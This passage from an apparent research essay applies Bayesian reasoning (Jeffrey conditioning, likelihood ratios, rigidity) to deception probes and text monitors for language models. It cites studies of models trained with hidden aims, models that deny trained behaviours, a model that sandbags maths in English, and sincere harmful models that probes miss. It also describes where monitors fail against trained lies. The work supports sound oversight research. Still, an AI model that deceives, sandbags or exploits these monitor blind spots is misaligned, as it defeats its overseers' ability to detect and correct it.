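Both the correction and this way of estimating the base rate assume that the distribution of scores within each category stays the same. Saerens and colleagues consider this natural when the researcher picks training examples by their label alone. It is a strong assumption for a deception probe, because the statements a model makes when told to pretend are not a random sample of its deceptions in use. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the distribution can also shift when a developer updates the model under the probe. Using a new base rate doesn't correct for that shift.

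An operator who can't estimate the base rate can report results for several possible base rates. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against impersonation and similar attacks, and recommends stating clearly the base rate behind each figure. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its interventions are correct 47.6% of the time if 1% of interactions are attacks, but only 8.3% of the time if 0.1% are. The table gives results for deception at several base rates.

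| Base rate of deception | P(D) after a balanced-set score of 0.8 (ratio 4) | P(D) after an alarm (ratio 73.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| 1.19% | 4.6% | 47% |
| 5% | 17% | 79% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% |

Some conclusions are less sensitive than others to uncertainty about the base rate. A score of 0.8 makes deception more likely than not only if the base rate is above 20%, and few operators would believe it is that high in ordinary traffic. For the alarm, the threshold is 1.35%, so an operator who is unsure whether the base rate is 1% or 2% can't say whether a flagged transcript is probably deceptive.

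The alternative is to report only the likelihood ratio, as a forensic expert might in court. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations, the ranking of the tools by their detection and false-positive rates is the same at any base rate, but the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the entries GPT-5.1 flagged would be real errors, so a flag roughly doubles the odds of an error.

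To update on a hidden aim (H), an observer needs to know why deception (D) is more or less common, as well as a range of base rates for it. Suppose the base rate of D is 5% because 21% of models have hidden aims. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 4 for D then raises P(H) from 21% to 29%. If hidden aims are still at 1% and ordinary models deceive more often, the same reading raises P(H) from 1% to 1.4%. An operator can avoid choosing a prior for H by reporting that the reading multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by 1.55, but that figure assumes that models with hidden aims produce deceptive transcripts 20% of the time and other models 1%.

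## Does the reading matter only through the category?

Even an observer who has the right probability for deception (D) needs a further assumption to reach a conclusion about a hidden aim (H). Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence both rely on rigidity, which for a probe means

P(H given D, reading) = P(H given D), and likewise for not-D.

Munk and colleagues state this condition explicitly for Jeffrey's rule, and it is built into virtual evidence. Switching between the two rules therefore doesn't help when the condition is false.

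### When high scores come from role-play

Suppose users ask for role-play in 0.9% of transcripts, whether or not the model has a hidden aim. The model then always plays a character who deceives somebody, and labellers count the transcript as deceptive. The 11,900 deceptive transcripts per million in the standing example could divide like this:

| Deceptive transcripts | Models with a hidden aim | Other models | Share with a hidden aim |
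|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Other deception | 1,910 | 990 | 66% |
| Total | 2,000 | 9,900 | 16.8% |

Deception in role-play is not evidence of a hidden aim, since 1% of models that deceive in role-play have one, the same share as among all models. The 16.8% figure is an average over two very different groups, and it stays correct after a reading only if the reading doesn't change their proportions.

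Role-play makes up 76% of all deceptive transcripts. If the probe responds mainly to role-play, it might make up 97% of the deceptive transcripts that score 0.8. P(H given D, this score) is then 3%, and an observer who is 80% confident of deception should conclude

new P(H) = 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.81% = 2.6%.

Jeffrey's rule gave 13.6% because it used 16.8% in place of the 3%.

Virtual evidence has the same problem. A ratio of 4 to 1 raised the probability of deception to 4.6% and the probability of a hidden aim to 1.5%. With the 3% figure, the probability of a hidden aim is instead 0.9%, slightly below the 1% the observer started with. The reading makes deception more likely but a hidden aim less likely, because it suggests that any deception is caused by role-play.

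The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the probe responds most strongly to deception that serves a hidden aim, P(H given D, this score) might be 40%. An observer who is 80% confident of deception should then be 32% confident of a hidden aim.

### A causal test for using the rule

Schwan and Stern (2017), in *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize*, describe cases where using Jeffrey's rule is irrational even though the learner can't express what they learned. They use d-separation, a test from causal modelling, to rule these cases out.

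To apply the test to a probe, we draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and check every path between the reading and H. Holding D fixed blocks a path if D is a link in a chain (H → D → reading) or a common cause of its neighbours on the path, but opens the path if two arrows on it point into D. If holding D fixed blocks every path, D d-separates the reading from H, and rigidity holds.

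The role-play example fails this test even though hidden aims have no direct effect on the score. Role-play affects both D and the score, which creates the path

H → D ← role-play → reading.

Role-play and a hidden aim are both possible causes of deception (D). A high score is evidence for role-play, so if the observer assumes that the transcript is deceptive, it makes a hidden aim less necessary as an explanation.

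Real probes may rarely pass this test. A probe computes its score from activations, while D is a fact about the transcript that those activations helped to produce. If a hidden aim leaves any trace in the activations beyond its effect on whether the transcript is deceptive, there is a path from H to the score that bypasses D. Failing the test doesn't prove that rigidity fails, since influences along different paths can cancel out, but an observer would need a reason to expect them to cancel. It is safer to treat rigidity as an approximation and measure how good it is.

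### Learning later that the instrument was faulty

Philosophers have a broader objection to rigidity. Confirmational holism is the view that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs, such as whether the light is good. Christensen's *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992) argues that this view conflicts with Jeffrey's rule, which had seemed a natural way to combine holism with degrees of belief.

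In 2009, the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg developed the complaint into an argument about learning that an earlier experience was unreliable. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, explains it with the example of Sabeen, who sees what looks like a red cube. Beforehand, she thinks the cube is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% confident that the lighting is normal and 10% confident that it is a trick light that can make the cube look either colour. A coin toss settled the colour and a die roll settled the lighting, so she regards them as independent.

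After looking, she should be 95% confident of red, which is 90% for normal lighting plus half of the remaining 10%. If she then notices the trick light, she should go back to 50%.

Jeffrey's rule with the categories "red" and "green" doesn't produce this result. Before she looked, the probability of a trick light was 10% given either colour. Rigidity keeps both figures at 10%, so lighting and colour are still independent after the update. Discovering the trick light therefore leaves her confidence in red at 95%.

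#### Replies to Weisberg

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to categories for which rigidity clearly fails. With suitable categories, later evidence can undermine the earlier judgement as it should. Sabeen could use the four combinations of lighting and colour as her categories, giving 90% to red under normal light, 0% to green under normal light, and 5% to each colour under the trick light. If she then discovered the trick light, her probability for red would return to 50%. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that the phenomenon is a problem for Jeffrey's rule. *The Art of Learning* (2017) instead accepts the complaint and proposes a different way of updating.

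Wagner's reply preserves the rule, but Sabeen can't use the rule to find the four new probabilities. Gallow proposes that she calculate them by working out what she should believe if each background theory were true, then averaging the results, weighted by the theories' old probabilities. Under normal lighting her evidence is that the cube is red, and under the trick light she has no evidence about its colour. This method gives the right answers, 95% and then 50%.

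Sabeen might instead condition on the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". Gallow shows that this would raise her probability of a trick light from 10% to 18%, and that a green-looking cube would do the same. A bookie could then sell her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99 beforehand and buy it back for $90 afterwards, so she would lose $9 whatever she saw. The same mistake with a probe is worse because deception is rare. An observer who gives a 20% chance that the probe is faulty, and who treats an alarm as establishing only that "the transcript is deceptive or the probe is faulty", would become 95% sure that the probe is faulty.

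Gallow's averaging rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories, a limitation Gallow acknowledges and sets out to repair. But if a trick light usually made things look red, a red-looking cube should make Sabeen suspect a trick light. The earlier observer who doubted the probe would make the same mistake by averaging with the old weights, which gave 38% instead of the correct 28%.

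#### A probe that fires on a topic

Suppose an observer adopts a probe's reading of 0.8 on a transcript as their credence in deception, and from it reaches a credence of 13.6% in a hidden aim. A week later, the developer finds that the probe gives high scores to any transcript about finance, including this one, or to any written in a salesman's style.

Before the reading, the observer had no reason to connect a fault in the probe with whether this transcript was deceptive. A Jeffrey update on D keeps the two independent, so when the observer learns of the fault, they stay at 80% and 13.6%. They can choose to lower the 80%, but their earlier update gives them no reason to.

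An observer who conditions on the alarm and includes a possible fault in their model avoids this problem. In the earlier example, a broken probe flagged 5% of transcripts, deceptive or not. After an alarm, the probability of a fault rises from 20% to 56% if the transcript is not deceptive, and falls to 1.7% if it is. The alarm has made deception and the fault dependent, so if the developer later confirms the fault, the probability of deception falls from 28% to 1.19%.

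Rigidity can therefore hold for one claim and fail for another. An update on D might give the right probability for a hidden aim today but the wrong one for a fault, and the observer would discover the mistake only after learning more about the probe.

Gallow argues that conditioning on appearances runs into the same problem. Sabeen could condition on "the cube appears red", but she might later learn that somebody had drugged her and made her a poor judge of how things appear to her. This objection has less force for probes, because anyone can look up a logged score again, and an observer who worries about the logging software can include possible logging errors in the model.

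### Why calibration is not enough

Humpherys and Jones divide the error from reporting only the most likely label into three parts. Adapted to the running example, their equation is

true P(H) = P(H given the most likely category) + hardening + posterior error + failure of rigidity.

Hardening is the difference between the weighted average from Jeffrey's rule and the figure for the most likely category alone. The posterior error comes from reporting the wrong probabilities for the categories. The last term is

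Σ P(C given reading) × [P(H given C, reading) − P(H given C)],

summed over the categories C. The table applies the equation to a displayed score of 0.8, assuming that P(H given D, this score) is 3%. The middle column is for a probe whose 0.8 is accurate in the observer's traffic, and the last is for the earlier test data, where only 12.6% of such transcripts were deceptive. The three corrections are in percentage points.

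| | 80% are deceptive | 12.6% are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) for the label "deceptive" | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Hardening | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Posterior error | 0 | −10.8 |
| Failure of rigidity | −11.0 | −1.7 |
| True P(H) | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The calibrated probe has no posterior error, yet Jeffrey's rule overstates the chance of a hidden aim by 11 points. A calibration check can't reveal this overstatement because it compares scores only with labels for deception, not with hidden aims. Humpherys and Jones note that the rigidity term can also cancel the hardening term, so an accurate final figure doesn't prove that each step was sound.

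Checking rigidity takes a different experiment. Humpherys and Jones recommend testing whether a patient's data help to predict the outcome among patients with the same diagnosis. For a probe, the tester would collect deceptive transcripts from models with and without hidden aims and compare their scores. If rigidity holds, the two sets of scores have the same distribution. In the role-play example the distributions would differ, because about 1.1% of the deceptive transcripts from models with hidden aims would score around 0.8, compared with 7% of those from other models. The tester would also have to compare the two groups' scores on transcripts that are not deceptive.

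The experiment needs models whose aims the tester knows, such as the one Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a fictional cloud company. A planted aim may affect activations differently from one that arises on its own, so passing the test would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Models that believe what they say

Rigidity also depends on which categories are used. A deception probe sorts transcripts by whether the model is knowingly misleading someone, but a model could do harm without knowingly misleading anyone.

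*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two models that behave in nearly the same harmful way. Training pushed one towards harmful behaviour that conflicts with its own idea of being helpful, and the other towards regarding the same behaviour as right. Deception probes caught the first more than 95% of the time and the second almost never. Haralambiev argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents and what it does, which a sincere model lacks.

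The evidence for this explanation is limited. The experiment used one artificial task and models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and Haralambiev does not claim that either model is really misaligned. When the second model processed somebody else's justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time. The probe's failure to flag the model's own justification therefore depended on the wording, which makes it less clear that a sincere belief was the cause. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe could beat guessing if the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour were as hard to predict as the output of a cryptographic function, but leaves open whether real models ever come close to that.

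Even so, the distinction affects what an observer can conclude when a probe raises no alarm. Suppose the observer gives a 1% chance that the model has a hidden aim, as before, and another 1% that it sincerely holds harmful beliefs. Suppose also that a sincere model deceives people no more often than an ordinary one, and that the probe responds to both in the same way. If the probe raises no alarm, the chance of a hidden aim drops to 0.86%, but the chance of sincere harmful beliefs stays at 1%. The result is weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim, and it is no evidence that the model's beliefs are harmless.

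A score might still carry information that the alarm discards. In one of Haralambiev's tests, honest examples averaged 1 and deceptive ones 0, while the sincere model scored about 10. If that pattern were common, an extremely "honest" score would be evidence of harmful beliefs. Rigidity would then fail within the category "not deceptive", where an observer might be least likely to look for a problem.

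### Choosing a remedy

The most direct repair for the role-play problem is to use finer categories. An observer who is 80% confident of deception could divide that into 77.5% for role-play and 2.5% for other deception. Jeffrey's rule then gives

0.775 × 1% + 0.025 × 66% + 0.2 × 0.81% = 2.6%,

which is the correct answer. But a single deception score doesn't say how to divide the 80%. The observer has to get that from somewhere else, such as the user's request, and rigidity has to hold for the new categories as well. Finer categories suit a human reviewer who can tell role-play from other deception but can't explain how.

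When the relevant context is recorded, the observer can condition on both it and the score. Suppose the probe raises false alarms on 1% of honest transcripts overall but on 20% of those about finance. Suppose also that deception is as common in finance transcripts as elsewhere and that the probe catches it as often. For a finance transcript, the alarm's likelihood ratio is then 73.2% / 20%, or about 3.7, instead of 73.2. The probability of deception after an alarm falls from 47% to 4.2%. If rigidity holds among finance transcripts, the probability of a hidden aim falls from 8.3% to 1.5%.

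This approach needs labelled data for each context, and those data quickly become scarce. If 2% of honest transcripts are about finance, a test set of 10,000 honest transcripts contains only 200 about finance, too few to estimate how often scores fall in narrow bands. The observer also has to suspect that finance matters before looking for its effect.

A variable for the probe's reliability accounts for some of the undiscovered faults, since the observer can assign a probability to "this probe responds to something other than deception" without knowing what that something is. But the observer must also guess how often such a probe would raise an alarm, and the answer depends heavily on that guess. A reliability variable also doesn't fix the role-play problem by itself. A probe that fires on deceptive role-play has correctly detected deception, so an observer could trust it completely and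 still be wrong about the hidden aim.

When a probe has a known test record, the best starting point is to condition on its score and the recorded context, and to include a variable for the probe's reliability in case faults come to light later. If the observer wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim, they also need scores from models with and without one. Better data on deception alone can't show whether rigidity holds, meaning whether the score is evidence about the hidden aim only through what it indicates about deception.

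## How should several readings be combined?

Suppose two probes score the same transcript, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.3. If an observer adopts each score in turn as their credence in deception (D) and then applies Jeffrey's rule, the last score determines their final credences. An observer who reads 0.8 and then 0.3 finishes 30% confident of deception and 5.6% confident of a hidden aim (H). In the opposite order, they finish at 80% and 13.6%.

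Likelihood ratios multiply, so their order doesn't matter. If the observer treats the scores as likelihood ratios of 4 to 1 and 3 to 7, the probability of deception rises from 1.19% to 2.0% in either order.

### Is order dependence a defect?

Order can matter even more when the readings are about different categories. In the earlier example, role-play makes up 76% of deceptive transcripts. One reading makes the observer 80% confident of deception, and another, from a role-play detector, makes them 10% confident of role-play.

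| Order of the updates | P(D) | P(role-play) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, then role-play | 54% | 10% | 30% |
| Role-play, then deception | 80% | 78% | 2.3% |

In the lower row, the reading about deception raises the probability of role-play from 10% to 78%, which erases the role-play detector's contribution. Diaconis and Zabell proved that when every combination of the two sets of categories is possible, the order of the updates is irrelevant only if each update leaves the other set's probabilities unchanged.

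Many philosophers have found this troubling. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner traces the worry to two assumptions. One is that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same beliefs, which he accepts. The other is that learning the same thing means arriving at the same new probability, which he calls "profoundly mistaken". Rudolf Carnap had already explained why in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A new probability reflects all of a person's evidence, both old and new.

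The two probes illustrate Carnap's point. Lowering the probability of deception from 80% to 30% means treating the 0.3 reading as evidence of about 9 to 1 against deception, while raising it from 1.19% to 30% means treating the same reading as evidence of about 36 to 1 in favour.

This is a good defence of Jeffrey's rule for a human reviewer whose latest judgement takes the earlier reading into account. But one probe's reading of 0.3 doesn't incorporate the other probe's 0.8, so an observer who replaces the 0.8 with 0.3 discards evidence.

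The order of the evidence should sometimes make a difference. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner’s Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, discusses a child who has knocked over a jar of paint and wonders about being spanked. A scowl followed by laughter is a better sign than laughter followed by a scowl. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replies that these are different pieces of evidence, not the same pieces rearranged. Petersen finds the reply too simple, since a film of one could be the film of the other run backwards. He contrasts the child's case with that of an investigator who infers where a bomb went off in an aeroplane from which rows of seats are intact, where the order in which the investigator notices the rows should not matter.

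In an agent's log, suspicion scores that climb during a task may mean something different from scores that fall, and an observer can condition on that pattern. The order in which the observer happens to open the files provides no evidence.

### Measuring the strength of the input

In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that its input is the strength of the new evidence. His version has the same form as the formula for virtual evidence, with a weight for each category. With two categories, the weights are the square root of the Bayes factor (the new odds divided by the old odds) and the inverse of that square root. Raising the probability of D from 1.19% to 80% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 332, so the weight is √332 for D and 1/√332 for not-D. Field used the logarithm of each weight to express the direct effect of a sensory stimulus.

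Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that this can't be how experience works. Suppose a glance at a cloth raises someone's confidence that it is green from 50% to 60%, a Bayes factor of 1.5. If each repeated glance has the same factor, ten glances raise that confidence to 98%, and anyone could become certain of a dimly lit cloth's colour by staring at it for long enough.

Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, keeps Field's mathematics but drops the link to stimuli. Bayes factors measure what a person learns. In a line that Petersen quotes, "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every factor after the first is 1. Wagner proved that the final probabilities are the same in either order if each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factors in both orders. The converse also holds if enough combinations of the categories are possible. An observer who learned the same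 things as the one who went from 1.19% to 80% and then 30%, but in reverse order, would go from 1.19% to 0.13% and then 30%.

Jeffrey once tried a simpler method, carrying over the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Wagner reports that in Jeffrey's own example this produced "probabilities" that added up to 441/437 instead of 1. In the deception example, going from 1.19% to 80% multiplies the probability by 67, which would take someone who starts at 30% above 100%. The same change multiplies the odds by 332, which would take them from 30% to 99.3%.

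Wagner's answer to Garber leaves open how to find the Bayes factor for a given experience. Petersen describes a case from Frank Döring in which two people see the same bluish-green shirt under neon light. One, who was nearly sure the shirt was blue, becomes less sure, while the other, who doubted it was blue, becomes more sure. On Wagner's account they learned different things, although in an obvious sense they saw the same thing. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* adds that the right factor may depend on beliefs about matters outside the categories. The alarm's ratio in the standing example depended on such a belief, falling from 73 to 33 once the observer allowed for a faulty probe.

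For a probe, though, the observer can estimate the factor from test data, and only needs to be careful about what the displayed number already includes.

#### Averaging and multiplying opinions

Munk and colleagues suggest that conflicting inputs to Jeffrey's rule might be combined in a mixture instead of applied one after the other. They leave the details for later work and note that a conflict may be a sign that the model is wrong. An equal mixture of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55. But an equal mixture of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8, so a second reading that agrees with the first doesn't raise the probability.

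In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg argue for combining opinions by multiplying their odds. In their example, you are 40% confident of something and read a columnist who is 80% confident of it. Averaging gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives 73%. Given some neutral assumptions, multiplying the odds is the only way of merging opinions that makes Jeffrey's rule give the same result whichever of two columnists you read first.

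Multiplying the odds given by several probes' scores is right only if the scores leave out the base rate. Suppose two probes both display 0.8 and make their errors independently. If both scores are calibrated on balanced data, each corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4, so the combined ratio is 16 and the probability of deception is 16%. If they are calibrated on the observer's own traffic, each corresponds to a ratio of 332, and the probability of deception is 99.9%.

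### Alarms that share their mistakes

Garber's point applies to probes. Running the same probe twice on the same activations gives the same score, because the calculation has no random element. Once the observer has seen one alarm, a repeat is certain whether or not the transcript is deceptive, so the repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A language model used as a text monitor may answer differently each time, so asking again can average out some noise, but it doesn't correct errors the monitor makes every time on the same transcript. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of honest transcripts every time, repeated alarms can't raise the likelihood ratio above 200, or the probability of deception above 71%.

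How to combine readings from two different monitors depends on how much their errors overlap. If a probe and a text monitor each have a true-positive rate of 73.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and they err independently, two alarms have a combined likelihood ratio of 73.2 × 73.2, or 5,358, which raises P(D) to 98.5%. If the two monitors always agree, the second alarm adds no information and P(D) stays at 47%.

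"Independently" here means independently within each category. Two good monitors will agree often across all traffic simply because both respond to deception, and that is harmless. What weakens their joint evidence is firing on the same honest transcripts. In general,

ratio for both alarms = ratio for the probe's alarm × P(monitor alarms given D and probe alarm) / P(monitor alarms given not-D and probe alarm).

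#### Estimating the joint ratio

The observer can measure this by running both systems on the same labelled transcripts and counting each combination of results. The counts below are invented.

| Result | Of 1,000 deceptive | Of 10,000 others | Likelihood ratio | P(D) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarm | 622 | 20 | 311 | 79% |
| Only the probe alarms | 110 | 80 | 14 | 14% |
| Only the text monitor alarms | 110 | 80 | 14 | 14% |
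| Neither alarms | 158 | 9,820 | 0.16 | 0.19% |

The text monitor also raises an alarm on only a fifth of the probe's false alarms, but this overlap cuts the joint ratio from 5,358 to 311. The table also shows why the observer shouldn't ignore a monitor that raises no alarm. A probe alarm gives a probability of 47% if nobody has run the text monitor, but 14% if the text monitor has run and raised no alarm.

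Shared false alarms are rare, so estimating their rate takes a lot of honest transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts instead of 10,000, the observer would expect to see two shared false alarms. If they saw none, their estimate of the shared rate, using the same Beta distribution as earlier, would be about 0.1%, which gives a ratio of roughly 620. They would have no grounds for claiming a ratio of 5,358, even if the systems erred independently.

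When monitors give full scores instead of alarms, there are too many combinations to count each one. The usual alternative is to fit a new model that turns both scores into a single score. If the two monitors always agree, the new model can give each half the weight, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. Gao combines monitors this way, training the new model only on scores from cases that the original monitors did not train on and keeping all versions of a case on the same side of that split. Otherwise, the new model would learn to give more weight to whichever monitor had memorised more.

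#### When a second alarm is bad news

Test data can't reveal a fault that appears only in deployment. Suppose two probes learned from the same examples, so either both work on this transcript or neither does. As before, the observer gives an 80% chance that they work, and working probes err independently. If broken probes flag everything, P(D) is 4.4% after one alarm and falls to 3.6% after a second. Because working probes sometimes miss, the second alarm raises the chance that the probes are broken from 93% to 97%.

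### Do activations add anything to the transcript?

An observer might hope that a probe and a text monitor are independent because one reads activations and the other reads words. Gao proves a limit on this hope. Let O be everything an outside reader can see, A the model's activations, and Y the fact of interest. A fixed model computes A from its input by a fixed procedure, so if O includes all of that input,

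A = f(O), and P(Y given O, A) = P(Y given O).

Anyone with the text, a copy of the model and enough computing power could calculate the activations. So any rule for raising alarms from activations is, in principle, also a rule for raising them from text.

Real readers have limited time and skill, so most people can learn something from a chess engine even though the position on the board already settles whether White can force a win. Similarly, a probe's score can shift the odds for an observer who has only a text monitor's grade. In one of Gao's tests, adding activations to a simple word-based classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at a strict threshold. Gao concludes from such gains only that activations improved on that particular classifier, not that they hold private information or reveal a hidden intent.

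Gao's theorem holds the model fixed, so it doesn't conflict with Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, where a probe separated two different models whose denials looked alike. Whether a model has a hidden aim is a question about its weights, which the transcript doesn't include. Activations depend on the weights as well as the text, so they can be evidence about a hidden aim even for a perfect reader of the transcript. The same is true if the reader can't see part of the input, such as the system prompt.

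### Many steps, many chances to alarm

A monitor that checks an agent at every step produces many readings about one run. If each harmless step has a false-positive rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The next table gives Gao's figures for harmless runs at p = 5% and the resulting probability that a run with at least one alarm is deceptive. The calculation assumes that a deceptive run contains a single deceptive step, which the monitor flags 73.2% of the time, and that 1.19% of runs are deceptive regardless of length.

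| Steps | Alarm somewhere in a harmless run | Alarm somewhere in a deceptive run | Likelihood ratio | P(D) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 73.2% | 15 | 15% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 78.2% | 3.5 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 83.1% | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 89.9% | 1.4 | 1.7% |

The alarm is nearly useless by twenty steps. To keep the false-positive rate for a ten-step run at 5%, the monitor would need a per-step rate of about 0.5%.

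Steps in a real run are rarely independent. Gao notes that without assuming independence, the false-alarm rate over ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It would be 5% if the same runs tripped the monitor at every step, perhaps because of their topic, and "at least one alarm" would then keep a likelihood ratio of about 15. Correlated mistakes therefore make "at least one alarm" more informative, although they weaken the evidence when two monitors both fire.

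#### What a long silence is worth

If every step in a run is quiet, the likelihood ratio is 26.8% / 95%, or 0.28, however many steps there are. The harmless steps are equally likely to be quiet in both kinds of run, so they cancel, and only the deceptive step affects the ratio. Twenty quiet steps therefore lower P(D) from 1.19% to 0.34%, the same as one quiet step would.

If a deceptive run were deceptive at every step and the monitor's misses were independent, ten quiet steps would be evidence of more than 300,000 to 1 against deception. But misses may also be correlated. If 26.8% of deceptive runs involve a kind of deception that the monitor can't detect, the likelihood ratio for silence never falls below 0.268, however long the silence lasts.

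#### Why multiplying can go wrong

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from each step assumes that every reading is evidence about the same category. If exactly one step in a deceptive run is deceptive, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the ratio for the run is the *average* of the step ratios. Wherever the deceptive step is, the other steps are harmless under both hypotheses, so their likelihoods cancel and only that step's ratio remains.

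In a ten-step run with one alarm, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 14.6 and the nine quiet steps have 0.28 each. The average is 1.7, which is slight evidence of deception. Multiplying the ratios gives about 1 to 6,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of honesty. With three alarms the average rises to 4.6, so the number of alarms is more informative than whether there was one. A monitor that halts the agent at its first alarm never produces this count, and Gao treats it as a separate policy that needs its own evaluation.

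### One case or several?

Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, asked roughly 100 colleagues in AI and medical statistics how likely a disease is after two positive tests and one negative. The disease affects 5% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. Jacobs deliberately didn't say whether all three tests were on the same person.

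The method that Jacobs associates with Jeffrey averages the probabilities of disease given each test result. That probability is 10.6% after a positive test and 0.9% after a negative one, so the answer is two thirds of 10.6% plus one third of 0.9%, or 7.3%, which is higher than the prior. The method associated with Pearl multiplies the likelihood ratios, 2.25 × 2.25 × 1/6, and gives 4.3%, which is lower than the prior.

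Of the seventeen people who replied, those in AI mostly multiplied. Most of the medical statisticians calculated the chance of the three results as if each test were on a new person. Three of them switched to multiplying when they updated, and nobody updated with the averaging rule. Jacobs shows that someone who switches this way can find the same results *less* likely after learning from them than before.

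He suggests that averaging suits an epidemiologist studying a population, while multiplying suits a doctor with one patient. Three tests on one patient all depend on the same state of health, and as Jacobs says of coins, flipping once and copying the outcome isn't the same as flipping twice. He also argues informally that the probability of disease should rise, because two positives in three is more than the 42.5% expected. That argument fails for a single patient, because the negative result outweighs the two positives together: a healthy person gets this combination 28.8% of the time and a sick person only 24.3%. For three different people, the 7.3% average correctly gives the expected share who are sick.

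The way to combine probe readings depends on whether they come from the same transcript. If three transcripts come from three unrelated models, averaging their probabilities of deception gives the expected share that are deceptive. If three monitors read one transcript, the observer should instead multiply their likelihood ratios, after adjusting for errors the monitors share.

Each transcript from a model may or may not be deceptive, but all of them are evidence about whether the model has a hidden aim. In the running example, two independent alarms on one transcript raise P(H) from 1% to only 16.6%, because even certainty that the transcript was deceptive would raise it only to 16.8%. An alarm on each of two transcripts is much stronger evidence. A single alarm is about 9 times as likely from a model with a hidden aim as from one without. If the transcripts are independent given whether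 the model has a hidden aim, alarms on both are about 80 times as likely, which raises P(H) from 1% to 45%.

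## Do measured error rates hold for the cases that matter?

The running example applies a true-positive rate of 73.2% and a false-positive rate of 1% to every transcript. These rates come from particular test sets, but an observer usually wants to apply them to other cases, such as a lie the model learned in training, a newer version of the model or a much longer prompt. Several studies from 2026 tested detectors under such changes, and performance often dropped enough to change what an observer should believe.

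### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions either honestly or falsely. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when not asked to lie. They also trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it. One treats every user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine endings when it translates into French, but claims to know nothing about the user's gender. Another deliberately makes maths mistakes, but only when the question is in English.

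They tried four detectors on both sets of lies:

- the Goldowsky-Dill probe
- a new probe, called Did-You-Lie, that reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no"
- GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the model's reasoning and its reply.

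Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. Rearranging the definition gives

true-positive rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate.

Every detector except GPT-5.5 Pro has a threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would raise an alarm. The table is based on the assumption that the same 1% false-alarm rate applies to the honest replies in the tests, and it uses the running example's prior of 1.19%.

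| Detector | Lies | Median balanced accuracy | Implied true-positive rate | Alarm's likelihood ratio | P(D) after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Prompted | 0.85 | 71% | 71 | 46% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Trained | 0.52 | 5% | 5 | 5.7% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Prompted | 0.81 | 63% | 63 | 43% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Trained | 0.65 | 31% | 31 | 27% |
| Unrelated questions | Prompted | 0.85 | 71% | 71 | 46% |
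| Unrelated questions | Trained | 0.50 | 1% | 1 | 1.19% |

The likelihood ratios are sensitive to the assumed 1% false positive rate. If the Goldowsky-Dill probe flagged 5% of the trained models' honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught 9% of their lies, and the ratio would be 1.8.

A different threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still carry information about trained lies. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The probe would then catch 68% of lies and flag 32% of honest replies, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Each alarm would therefore be weaker evidence of a lie than at the original threshold, despite the better balanced accuracy.

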